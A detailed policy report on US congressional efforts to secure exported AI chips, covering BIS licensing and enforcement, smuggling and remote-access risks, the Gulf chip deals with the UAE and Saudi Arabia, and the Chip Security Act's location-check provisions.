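# Congress and the security of exported AI chips: the Chip Security Act, the GAIN AI Act and the Gulf chip deals

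## How the United States controls AI chip exports, and what Congress can do about it

AI chips are processors powerful enough to train or run advanced AI models. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, and US law restricts which foreign buyers may have the best ones. Since spring 2025, members of Congress from both parties have argued over what conditions the United States should place on exporting these chips. They have focused mostly on large sales to the Gulf states and on two bills. The Chip Security Act would require checks on where exported chips are. The GAIN AI Act, which its supporters tried to pass as part of the annual defense bill, would give American buyers priority over buyers in China.

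The security risk comes mainly from chips in large numbers, because training an advanced model takes thousands of them working together in a data center. A data center that serves a bank can later serve an army. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, warns in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that computing power on this scale can help a hostile state develop weapons, spy on and disrupt computer networks, and spread disinformation. If the data center is abroad, American officials also find it harder to monitor the owner, who may resell the machines or rent them to someone who could not legally have bought them.

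### From application to delivery

Congress gave the executive branch its current powers over AI chip exports in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets the details by regulation. When the regulations require a license, the exporter applies to BIS, which screens the parties against its watch lists and can have someone visit the buyer before it decides. BIS refers the application to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, each of which recommends approval, denial or return without action. If the departments disagree, the case goes up through a dispute procedure, and BIS then records the decision. BIS processed 37,943 applications for goods of every kind in 2023, 53 percent more than ten years earlier, according to *Export Controls* (2025), a study by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office.

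A license can carry conditions, which for AI chips could include keeping the chips at a specified site or ruling out certain customers. The reviewing departments propose many of these conditions and regard them as critical to national security, but BIS issues the license. Defense officials told GAO that BIS had removed conditions from seven licenses after the departments had agreed on them. BIS acknowledged doing so in five cases and said the conditions either repeated promises the exporter had made or were irrelevant to the transaction. Anyone who wants a license to include security terms for a foreign data center therefore has to rely on BIS to keep them in.

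After goods are exported, BIS relies largely on visits to check on them. An export control officer, a BIS agent posted at an embassy or consulate, goes to the buyer's premises, looks for the goods and asks how the buyer is using them. BIS made 1,509 checks in 2023, including visits before licensing. It had 25 of these officers abroad in July 2026, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler (2026), gave the same number and asked Congress to pay for 65. One officer may cover several countries. BIS's *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program* page, which dates from when there were only eleven posts, lists the United Arab Emirates, Israel and Malta under Dubai, and Australia, Singapore and Malaysia under Singapore.

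The Commerce Department's inspector general has examined how well the visits work for the controls on Russia and Belarus. The review did not cover chips, but BIS uses the same kind of check for both. *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes specialists who searched millions of shipping records largely by hand to decide which buyers to visit. One looked back twelve months and another five years. Of 676 checks in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, 94 were inconclusive, which can happen because a buyer refuses to cooperate or the officer cannot find the business. The auditors also calculated that BIS checks less than 1 percent of the items exported each year. BIS objected that most American exports, such as farm goods, lie outside its authority or pose no risk. The objection is fair, and we can learn little about chips from the percentage. Even a successful visit,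 though, only establishes where a chip was that day.

### Diversion and remote access

Diversion means that a legally exported chip moves to a place or user its license does not allow. In March 2026 the Justice Department unsealed an indictment alleging a scheme to smuggle more than $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to customers in China, according to the advocacy group FDD Action's *Support Export Control Legislation at HFAC Markup* (2026). Kessler described to Congress what appears to be the same case, involving three defendants and a route through Southeast Asia.

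Remote access lets a company use chips without moving them. A company in Shanghai, for example, could rent time on a data center in Malaysia, send its data over the network, train a model on the machines there, and download the result. An inspector who visited the data center would find every chip in its rack. For a long time, this arrangement also broke no rule. BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing capacity through the cloud was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Diversion and remote access therefore need different remedies. Checking a chip's location can expose diversion but is useless against remote access. To police that, the authorities need to know who the data center's customers are and who owns those customers.

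Nobody knows how many chips smugglers bring into China. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, used a probabilistic model to extrapolate from known cases. It estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Smuggled chips would have made up between 1 and 40 percent of the computing capacity for training that China acquired that year, and about 10 percent at the median. The estimate supports the view that smuggling is a serious matter, but its range is too wide to show whether enforcement has reduced it.

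The research group Epoch AI has since added up the public allegations through the end of 2025. They involve computing power equivalent to almost 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or a quarter of what China is estimated to have imported legally or made itself. Epoch AI says the true total could be higher or lower, partly because most of the allegations remain unproven in court. Its figure covers several years and uses a different unit from the CNAS figure, so the two can't be compared to find a trend.

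### The diffusion rule and its replacement

In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have extended licensing for AI chips to the whole world and sorted countries into tiers. It also covered the weights of certain AI models, the numbers that a model learns in training. Industry and partner governments protested, as the law firm Morrison Foerster recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). On May 13, 2025, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would replace it. The replacement took eighteen months. Until then, no general framework covered large data centers abroad, and Washington could obtain what it wanted from them only through individual licenses or bargains with host governments, as it did in the Gulf.

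The announcement also caused confusion about whether an older license requirement still applied. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a license to supply AI chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company took delivery. Chinese AI companies may have used the confusion to buy chips, including Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, without a license through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia, according to a Reuters report that Quartz (2026) summarized. On May 31, 2026, after a year of confusion, BIS issued what it called a clarification, stating that the requirement had been in force all along, as the law firm Baker McKenzie reports in *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

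Meanwhile, the administration had loosened the rules for direct sales to China. Since 2022, BIS had presumed that it would deny any license for a high-end AI chip. In January 2026, it began to consider some chips case by case if they were already on sale in the United States, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). In December 2025, President Trump had announced that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200, an older chip than the Blackwells, if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. The government collects its share as a tariff when the chips pass through the United States on their way to China, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

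The replacement for the diffusion rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and extends licensing to remote access for the first time. Anyone who ships or transfers AI chips to any country now needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of chip speed, or roughly 760 H200 chips at a little under 16,000 units each. Because of an executive order, the rule's text uses "super intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", but the term refers to the same chips.

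The rule counts an operator's sites together if they are linked to work as one. A data center that takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive also needs a license, and those that already had such customers must obtain one within 90 days, by mid-February 2027. The rule is not a ban, since BIS will judge applications case by case, and it exempts the systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend things to their users. A Chinese company could presumably still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected operators, though training one large model that way would be awkward. Above all, the rule depends on what sellers and data centers know. It requires them to investigate who owns their customers, but BIS has few people abroad to check whether they have done so.

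The rule also requires licenses to export AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. American-owned companies are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. The rule repeals most of the diffusion rule and restores the license requirement that preceded it for a longer list of countries, including the Gulf states. As an "interim final" rule, it already binds exporters, but BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, and may still change it.

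### What Congress can do

Congress voted on none of these changes. An administration can reinterpret its own regulations, and the next administration can undo them. FDD Action cites this as a reason to put controls into statute, where a president cannot trade them away at a summit. The administration would lose some room to bargain, which is one reason to expect any White House to resist such bills.

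Bills on export controls go to the Foreign Affairs Committee in the House and the Banking Committee in the Senate. On April 22, 2026, the House committee considered 22 measures, most of them on export controls, and sent them all to the full House. Almost all its members supported stricter enforcement, but they were divided over who in the government should write the rules. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) records votes of 44 to 0 for doubling the time limit on prosecuting violations to ten years, 43 to 1 for paying whistleblowers a share of the fines, and 41 to 3 for posting more export control officers abroad. A bill to promote exports of American AI technology passed 37 to 7. The closest vote, 25 to 19, was on a bill to let the Departments of State, Defense and Energy propose their own export rules.

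After a committee approves a bill, both chambers have to pass the same text and the president has to sign it before it becomes law. Many bills never get a floor vote, so members often try to attach measures that would otherwise wait to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), a defense policy bill that the two chambers' Armed Services committees write and Congress passes every year.

Congress also sets the bureau's budget. For fiscal year 2027, Kessler requested $301 million for enforcement, up from $122 million, and 669 positions, up from 299. Such plans are not always fulfilled. In June 2025, Kessler told a House subcommittee that the previous year's request would raise the number of officers abroad to 30, as Export Compliance Daily reported in *House Bill Would Add Export Control Officers at BIS* (2025). Thirteen months later, the bureau had 25 officers abroad.

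Finally, Congress can conduct oversight. Committees question officials at hearings, and members can ask for audits. The GAO study of export licensing began with a request from Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate. Any member can write a letter, but recipients don't have to answer unless they are subpoenaed. Only a committee's chair or majority can issue a subpoena, so the minority mostly writes letters. In November 2026, House Democrats were seeking records on whether officials had mishandled a diversion investigation in Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

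The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which the House set up in 2023, can hold hearings, issue subpoenas and publish findings and recommendations, but it cannot send a bill to the floor. Members who want a law must introduce a bill and wait for the Foreign Affairs Committee to take it up. In April 2025 the Select Committee recommended more money for BIS, and by July bills in both chambers included an increase, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025). BIS had also asked for an increase, so it is hard to tell how much the recommendation contributed.

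## The Gulf chip deals and the House China committee's letters

A month before the Gulf deals, the House Select Committee was asking where Nvidia's chips had gone. It was investigating DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had surprised Washington with an AI model it said it had trained for only $5.6 million. On April 16, 2025, the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar of Michigan, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, published its report, *DeepSeek Unmasked*.

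### DeepSeek and the questions to Nvidia

The committee concluded that DeepSeek's app sent Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a designated Chinese military company, and that DeepSeek's model altered answers to suit the Communist Party. It thought it highly likely that DeepSeek had copied American models by training on their outputs. It found that DeepSeek appeared to use tens of thousands of Nvidia chips that now need a license for export to China.

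The evidence about the chips was thin. The estimate of at least 60,000 processors came from the analytics firm SemiAnalysis, according to Claims Journal (2025). In its press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), the committee wrote only that DeepSeek "may" have obtained them by circumventing export controls. Some could have been legal when DeepSeek bought them, because Nvidia had designed one model, the H20, to comply with earlier rules, and the administration had only just restricted it.

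Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi wrote to Nvidia the same day and gave it until April 30 to respond. They asked for information on customers from 11 Asian countries who had bought more than 499 AI chips since 2020, and on who ultimately used the chips, with particular attention to Malaysia and Singapore. Nvidia replied publicly that it followed the government's directions "to the letter" and that it shipped products associated with Singapore to other places, including the United States and Taiwan, "not to China". This reply described where Nvidia shipped its products, but the committee had also asked what happened to them afterwards.

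The committee obtained documents about Nvidia's dealings with DeepSeek, which Moolenaar described in a January 28, 2026, letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (House Select Committee on China, 2026). He wrote that Nvidia's staff had helped DeepSeek train more efficiently, and that Nvidia had boasted in an internal report that DeepSeek's V3 model needed only 2.788 million hours of processor time on H800 chips. Moolenaar did not say that the documents showed an illegal sale. Nvidia could lawfully sell the H800 in China until October 2023, and DeepSeek was not on any US blacklist when Nvidia helped it.

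Moolenaar complained that Nvidia had treated DeepSeek as an ordinary civilian customer and that the Chinese military had later begun using DeepSeek's models. He argued that if Nvidia could not rule out military use, the government could not rely on exporters' assurances without strict enforcement. He asked Lutnick for guidance on keeping military users away from the H200 chips that the administration had agreed to sell to China, for rules on the use of Chinese AI models in the United States, and for a briefing by February 13. He also wrote that enforcement was essential even if it ended H200 sales to China.

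By then Moolenaar had been contesting the administration's sales policy for six months. On July 18, 2025, he wrote to Lutnick to object to renewed H20 sales and request a briefing (*Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining US AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review*, 2025). In the letter, he argued that Chinese companies were already using H20s to build supercomputers in breach of US rules. By his figures, roughly 4,550 H20s meet the official definition of a supercomputer, and the Chinese company Tencent had reportedly trained a large model on a cluster that almost certainly exceeded that threshold. In December 2025 he wrote to Lutnick again, this time about the H200, and asked for a briefing by January 15 (House Select Committee on China, 2025).

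Democrats were more concerned with how the administration made its decisions. On July 27, 2025, Krishnamoorthi and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote to Lutnick that they no longer had confidence in the interagency review that Congress had required in 2018 (House Select Committee on China Democrats, 2025).

In August 2026 the committee released a letter from Moolenaar to Kessler, the head of BIS, about the factories that make chips to other companies' designs (*Moolenaar: AI Chipmaker End-User Restrictions Undermined by Loopholes*, 2026). A BIS rule requires these factories to check who is ordering, because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made nearly three million components for a Chinese design firm that passed them to Huawei. Moolenaar asked Kessler to make clear that the rule was still in force and to brief the committee by August 31 on any diversion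 that had resulted from ignoring it. Lawmakers also continued to scrutinize Nvidia, questioning its export compliance in December 2026 after interviewing its top lawyer (Cyprus Mail, *US lawmakers question Nvidia's export control oversight after lawyer interview*, 2026).

### What the Gulf states were to receive

The Gulf deals raised the question of whether chips exported to U.S. partners could be diverted. President Trump announced the deals on a trip to the Middle East in May 2025, days after his administration said it would rescind the diffusion rule. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #55*. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, would receive 100,000 of these, and the rest would go to American companies building data centers in the UAE.

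G42 is also leading the design and construction of a ten-square-mile campus in Abu Dhabi. Its partners include OpenAI, Nvidia, Oracle and Cisco, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*. American companies would therefore control most of the chips, on a site that an Emirati company is building.

The Saudi plans were vaguer. The kingdom's sovereign wealth fund agreed to acquire "several hundred thousand" chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD, according to CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls*. Humain, a Saudi government-backed company, plans to buy up to 600,000 Nvidia chips in all and is working with Elon Musk's xAI on a 500-megawatt data center, according to IBS Electronics' *U.S. Clears Export of 35,000 NVIDIA Blackwell Chips*.

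Officials said much less about security than about chips and investment. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, spoke of "rigorous security guarantees to stop diversion or unauthorised access", The National (2025) reported. The administration insisted the UAE agreement contained safeguards but did not answer questions about the Saudi one, according to Export Compliance Daily's *More Democratic Lawmakers Criticize US AI Deals With UAE, Saudis* (2025). Fifteen months later, Meeks was still asking Lutnick for the text of any agreement with the UAE on diversion. Without it, members of Congress could not tell who would inspect the sites, how often, or what would happen if chips went missing.

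### The arguments over security

The leaders of the Select Committee reacted in much the same way, and neither asked for a ban on chip sales to the Gulf. Krishnamoorthi warned that China could use such arrangements to siphon off American technology, and said that the spread of American AI abroad should come with "strict national security safeguards", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmaker Criticizes Possible Chip Exports to UAE, Saudi Arabia* (2025). Moolenaar called for "scrutiny and verifiable guardrails", according to The Hill's *Trump walks 'geopolitical tightrope' in AI race*.

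Senate Democrats went further on May 19, 2025, when Chuck Schumer, Elizabeth Warren and six other senators urged Lutnick and Secretary of State Marco Rubio to reconsider the deals. In their letter, released as *Trump's Middle East Chip Deals Are the Art of the Steal*, they called the agreements a "breathtaking rollback" of the controls that had preserved America's lead, according to The Cipher Brief, and asked for guardrails against leaks to China and Russia.

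David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, answered that diversion would be easy to detect. He argued that advanced chips are installed in server racks too big and heavy to slip out of a building, so an inspector can count them. This is a reasonable point about a few very large sites with known operators, but it is less reassuring about the trade as a whole, since smugglers do move servers. According to a 2026 House Select Committee on China report on how China acquires AI technology, prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two people in August 2025 with exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, in a scheme that sent at least 21 shipments through Singapore and Malaysia. Counting the chips also requires inspectors, and the BIS post in Dubai covers other countries as well as the UAE.

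Counting the chips would not detect remote access either. The committee cited press reports that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was using a cloud company to deploy about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia. Krishnan's reference to "unauthorised access" suggests that the administration had considered the problem, though he did not explain how the guarantees would work.

The administration could also point out that American companies would receive 400,000 of the 500,000 chips a year. These companies have offices, staff and other business subject to US law, so they have more to lose from breaking the rules than a foreign reseller does. This argument does not apply to the 100,000 chips for G42, the company that worried members most.

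Moolenaar said he had raised concerns about G42 in 2024 because of its reported links to China. In a later letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Warren cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that US intelligence had intercepted communications about a Chinese plan to use China's relationship with G42 to steal American technology. The *Journal*'s report does not establish that G42 helped. G42 maintained that it could both house and own advanced chips safely, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). Outsiders would need an independent audit of G42's systems and customers to judge that claim.

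Some Democrats objected to putting so much computing power abroad, however well it was guarded. In a joint statement on May 16, 2025, five Democratic senators and Representatives Jim Himes and Raja Krishnamoorthi said that they had "worked hard to ensure the most powerful AI systems" were built in the United States (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Coons, Shaheen, Reed, Kelly, Himes, Krishnamoorthi on Trump's Middle East AI Giveaway*, 2025). Location checks would not address this concern. The administration's answer was the UAE's promise to match its own projects with investment in AI infrastructure in the United States.

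The administration also argued that if Washington refused to sell, the Gulf states would turn to Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips. Sacks said he was "genuinely perplexed" that anyone calling themselves a "China Hawk" could doubt the benefits of the deals. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute made a longer-term case in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (2026), arguing that setting security standards now would encourage emerging markets to choose American technology over Chinese.

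In 2025, at least, Huawei could not have replaced Nvidia in the Gulf. US officials estimated that it could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, according to the Select Committee's 2026 report. That was less than half of the UAE's annual allowance, and Chinese companies wanted those chips too. Huawei may well produce more in future, so the argument that it could replace Nvidia has some force for contracts that last many years. But Huawei's limited output also put the United States in a strong negotiating position in May 2025, and it could have asked for a lot. In *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) proposed judging the deals by whether Trump had used that leverage to reduce the risks.

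### From licenses to license-free exports

The first approvals were cautious. In October 2025, Semafor reported that the administration had approved Nvidia chips for a limited set of companies in the UAE deal, but not for G42. In November it authorized direct sales to G42 and Humain, allowing both to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. For G42 that was, at most, about a third of one year's allowance under the May agreement. The approvals included security and reporting requirements that BIS would monitor, and barred the companies from reselling the chips or giving unauthorized users indirect access, according to IBS Electronics.

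As written, these conditions addressed both diversion and remote access, and the small volumes let BIS see how the companies behaved before it approved more. The UAE's ambassador in Washington said that the first chips under the agreement arrived in May 2026. Soon after, on July 10, BIS dropped the license requirement for G42 and its subsidiary Core42.

The new rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), moved the UAE into a group of countries with the loosest controls. Emirati government agencies, G42 and Core42 may now receive AI chips in the UAE without a license. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries may do the same. BIS also promised to look favorably on license applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment company.

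The rule is narrower than some press reports suggested. The National Law Review (2026) notes that BIS must approve companies by name. Other buyers in the UAE still need a license for AI chips. The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. If the two companies have not "become U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply to keep it. BIS did not explain what becoming a US company would involve.

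Approved companies must still follow the separate rules on forbidden users and uses. Under the November 2026 rule on remote access, G42 would presumably need a license to provide significant computing power to Chinese companies.

Critics, however, think the rule gave up a lot of oversight. BIS cannot attach license conditions where no license is required, and the rule itself does not require audits, location checks or reports on customers. The May 2025 guarantees may cover these, but only the two governments know whether they do. Proposals such as the Chip Security Act would write location checks into law instead of leaving them to a private agreement.

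The rule also changed who reviews requests from other companies in the UAE to join the approved list. The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide and must consult the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser, but does not have to consult the Defense and Energy officials who review ordinary license applications.

In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the change by citing the UAE's military partnership with the United States, its commitment to prevent diversion, and its support for Operation Epic Fury in the war with Iran. The first two are reasons to expect cooperation on security. Help in a war may be a good reason to reward an ally, but it doesn't help BIS assess G42's customers.

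Warren wrote to Lutnick on August 5, 2026, to challenge the decision. She noted that the UAE, unlike every other country with the same status, belongs to none of the international groups that coordinate export controls. She also cited press reports that the administration had overruled career staff who warned that technology could reach China. In her seven questions, she asked for any analysis the department had done of the UAE's history as a transit point for goods bound for China and Iran, and of the risk of Chinese military or intelligence agencies gaining access to G42's chips.

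### The Trump family's business with the UAE

Democrats had suspected a personal motive from the start. In May 2025, those on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee described Trump's trip as a lesson in how foreign governments can use their influence to benefit a president personally. On January 31, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan had bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, for $500 million. Sheikh Tahnoon is the UAE's national security adviser, a brother of its president and the chairman of G42.

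Ro Khanna, by then the Select Committee's ranking member, gave the details in a February 4 letter to the US attorney for Delaware, where one of the companies was reportedly registered. He wrote that the parties had signed four days before Trump's inauguration and that $187 million of the first payment went to Trump family entities. The House Select Committee on China Democrats (2026) published the letter, in which Khanna also cited the Constitution's ban on foreign states' payments to US officials. He also asked World Liberty Financial for its records, according to The Block's *House launches probe into $500 Million UAE deal* (2026).

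A week later, Meeks, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove and other senior House Democrats asked the Commerce Department's acting inspector general to investigate whether the investment had influenced the May 2025 chip approval (letter released by House Oversight Democrats, 2026). When Democrats raised the matter at a hearing, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, called the UAE an "incredibly important partner", according to MEXC.

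The July rule renewed the dispute, partly because MGX had used a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, as reported in *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). In the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips to UAE* (2026), Warren called the arrangement a "corrupt deal" and demanded testimony from Lutnick and Kessler.

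The timing gives Congress good reason to ask questions, but it does not prove that the administration approved the chips in exchange for the investment. The administration also had strategic and commercial reasons to court the UAE, and both explanations could be partly true. None of the license conditions addressed the conflict of interest, nor could they have, because even perfect data center security would not change it.

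At a House hearing in July, Kessler testified that he had not discussed export restrictions on the UAE with World Liberty Financial or the Trump family. He did not say whether Lutnick had. On August 19, Kamlager-Dove and Meeks asked Lutnick whether he had, according to the Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove's *Kamlager-Dove, Meeks Demand Answers from Lutnick on Trump's Financial Interests* (2026). They also asked whether the White House had requested the UAE's new status, and asked for the other departments' recommendations, including any dissents.

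## The Chip Security Act: checking where exported chips are

In August 2026 members of Congress were still asking what the UAE had promised about diversion. The Chip Security Act would write a safeguard against diversion into law for buyers in every country. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) as S. 1705 on May 8, 2025, just before the Gulf deals. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, followed with H.R. 3447 on May 15. Huizenga and the House Foreign Affairs Committee have since heavily rewritten the bill. The original would have required every exported AI chip to carry a means of checking its location, but under the latest House text a company's written assurance could be enough.

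### The bills of May 2025

Both bills covered the chips and computers that BIS lists under a few classification codes, chiefly 3A090 for advanced chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. The commerce secretary would have had 180 days after enactment to require a location check on any such product before a company exported it or transferred it to someone else abroad. The requirement would have applied whether or not the export needed a license, so it would have covered chips for G42 even after BIS dropped the license requirement in July 2026. It would not have applied to chips already in foreign data centers unless they were transferred to someone else or moved to another country.

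Anyone exporting chips under a license or other authorization would also have had to tell BIS promptly if they received credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached the wrong user, or had been tampered with.

Commerce would then have had a year to study stronger mechanisms, including ways to verify a chip's workload (the kind of computing it does) and ways to change how a chip works after someone acquires it illicitly. For each mechanism, Commerce would have had to consider the cost, the effect on performance and the risk of new security weaknesses, and estimate what a smuggler would have to spend to defeat it at scale. It would have had two more years to require any mechanism it chose. Cotton's bill required Commerce to do the study with the secretary of defense, while Huizenga's version left Defense out.

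The bill's preamble also said that better detection of smuggling could allow "streamlined and larger shipments" to more international partners. The operative text would only have required Commerce to send Congress any recommendations it had for loosening controls on chips with approved mechanisms, two years after enactment and annually for three years after that. Allies would not have received better terms automatically.

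The official bill record lists eight original sponsors of the House bill, four from each party. The Republicans were Huizenga, John Moolenaar, Rick Crawford and Darin LaHood, and the Democrats were Foster, Raja Krishnamoorthi, Ted Lieu and Josh Gottheimer. According to their joint announcement, *Huizenga, Foster, Moolenaar, and Krishnamoorthi Introduce the Chip Security Act*, five of the eight led the Select Committee or sat on the House Intelligence Committee. The sponsors presented the bill as a response to reports of smuggling, a month after the Select Committee's report on DeepSeek.

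Republicans have mostly cited military competition with China in arguing for the bill. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the United States needed confidence that exported chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military", according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). Moolenaar also cited American jobs, and both he and Huizenga said that the bill carried out President Trump's AI Action Plan. The link to Trump's plan lets Republicans support the bill without seeming to oppose the White House. Among Democrats, Krishnamoorthi had asked for strict safeguards on AI sent abroad, and Foster has focused on whether the technology works, and he believes it does.

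Outside Congress, FDD Action argues that BIS cannot keep up with smuggling unless technology helps companies notice and report it. Its *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that smugglers brought more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China in three months of 2025, and a Reuters report that DeepSeek trained a model on smuggled Blackwell chips. These reports support the case for better detection, but they can't show how many smuggled chips a location check would have caught.

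### How a location check works

AI chips need a method of finding their location other than the satellite positioning that phones can use, according to ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*. The usual proposal is to measure how long a chip takes to respond to a message.

Suppose a trusted server in Singapore sends a random number to a chip, which signs it with a secret key stored inside the chip and sends the result back. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives within 4 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 800 km round trip, so the chip is no more than 400 km from the server. The chip cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km from Singapore, because a round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds.

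The random number and the key make it hard to cheat. If a smuggler sets up an ordinary computer in Singapore to answer for the chip, it can't answer correctly without the key. If it forwards the question to the real chip in Shenzhen, the reply comes too late. The check fails if someone copies the key out of the chip.

Real networks are slower than this calculation assumes, because cables take detours and network equipment adds delay. These delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is, so a fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow reply is ambiguous. A chip in the right building behind a congested network might take 30 milliseconds to reply, and someone would have to find out why. A chip that doesn't reply at all may have gone to China, or it may be broken or in storage.

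One server also gives only a distance. Kuala Lumpur and part of Sumatra lie within 400 km of Singapore, so a 4-millisecond reply could come from Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia. Servers in several places could narrow this down, but a rough location may be good enough for keeping chips out of China.

The larger gap is remote access, because the location check cannot show who is using the chip. The original bills included a study of workloads that might have led to a partial remedy, but Huizenga dropped the study from his later texts.

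### From location checks to audits and attestations

By August 29, 2025, Huizenga had drafted a milder version, the *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), for that year's defense bill. It gave Commerce a year instead of 180 days and widened the meaning of "chip security mechanism". A signal from the chip, periodic audits at the buyer's site, or periodic certifications by an American company that controlled the chips would each qualify. Commerce could not use the amendment to require kill switches (which disable a chip remotely), geofencing (which stops a chip from working outside a set area), or location checks built into the hardware.

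The committee took up a new substitute version of the bill on March 26, 2026. A week earlier, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). This appears to be the $2.5 billion case that Kessler later described to Congress. The day before the vote, the Justice Department announced a separate case against two Americans and a Chinese national. The committee approved the bill 42 to 0, according to the legislative news site Legis1, although Bloomberg Law initially reported a voice vote.

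Members voted unanimously for a bill that left Commerce a lot of freedom. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the mechanisms could include on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers. Commerce still had a year to act. Exporters no longer had to be able to locate a chip, only to verify, "to the maximum extent practicable", whether someone had illegally diverted it to a "destination of concern".

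Huizenga's next version, which he offered for the 2027 defense bill, called for an assessment before any rule. Under the *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated June 28, Commerce would begin studying possible mechanisms and their costs on the day of enactment. It would report to Congress within 210 days, propose regulations within 270 and issue a final rule within a year. The rule would have to require mechanisms, but only "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" in the department's report.

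The June text still contains a mandate. Commerce must go beyond a study and recommend a set of mechanisms that would detect smuggling effectively. But Commerce chooses the mechanisms, which may differ by region and company, and it could comply fully without requiring any chip to send a signal.

Several other duties are also weaker than in May 2025:

- The final rule "may" require companies to report problems to BIS, where the original bills made reporting compulsory. If Commerce does include the duty, it could cover more cases, because a company would have to report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, even without credible information that it had.
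- Destinations of concern are countries under a US arms embargo, plus any that Commerce adds. A chip that someone moved without permission from Malaysia to Thailand would have fallen under the original reporting duty. The June mechanisms need not detect it unless Commerce puts Thailand on the list.
- Commerce "may" require stronger mechanisms later, where the original bills obliged it to do so once it had found them appropriate.
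- The text covers only products designed or marketed for data centers, and it excludes ordinary central processors and network switches.

The choice of mechanism would matter a great deal for the Gulf. The American companies due to receive most of the UAE's chips could provide their own attestations for those chips if they continuously controlled the chips' operation, repair and disposal. The June text also allows attestations from any other entity that Commerce considers reliable, but it sets conditions on control only for American companies and their subsidiaries. It is therefore unclear what G42 would have to prove if Commerce accepted its attestations.

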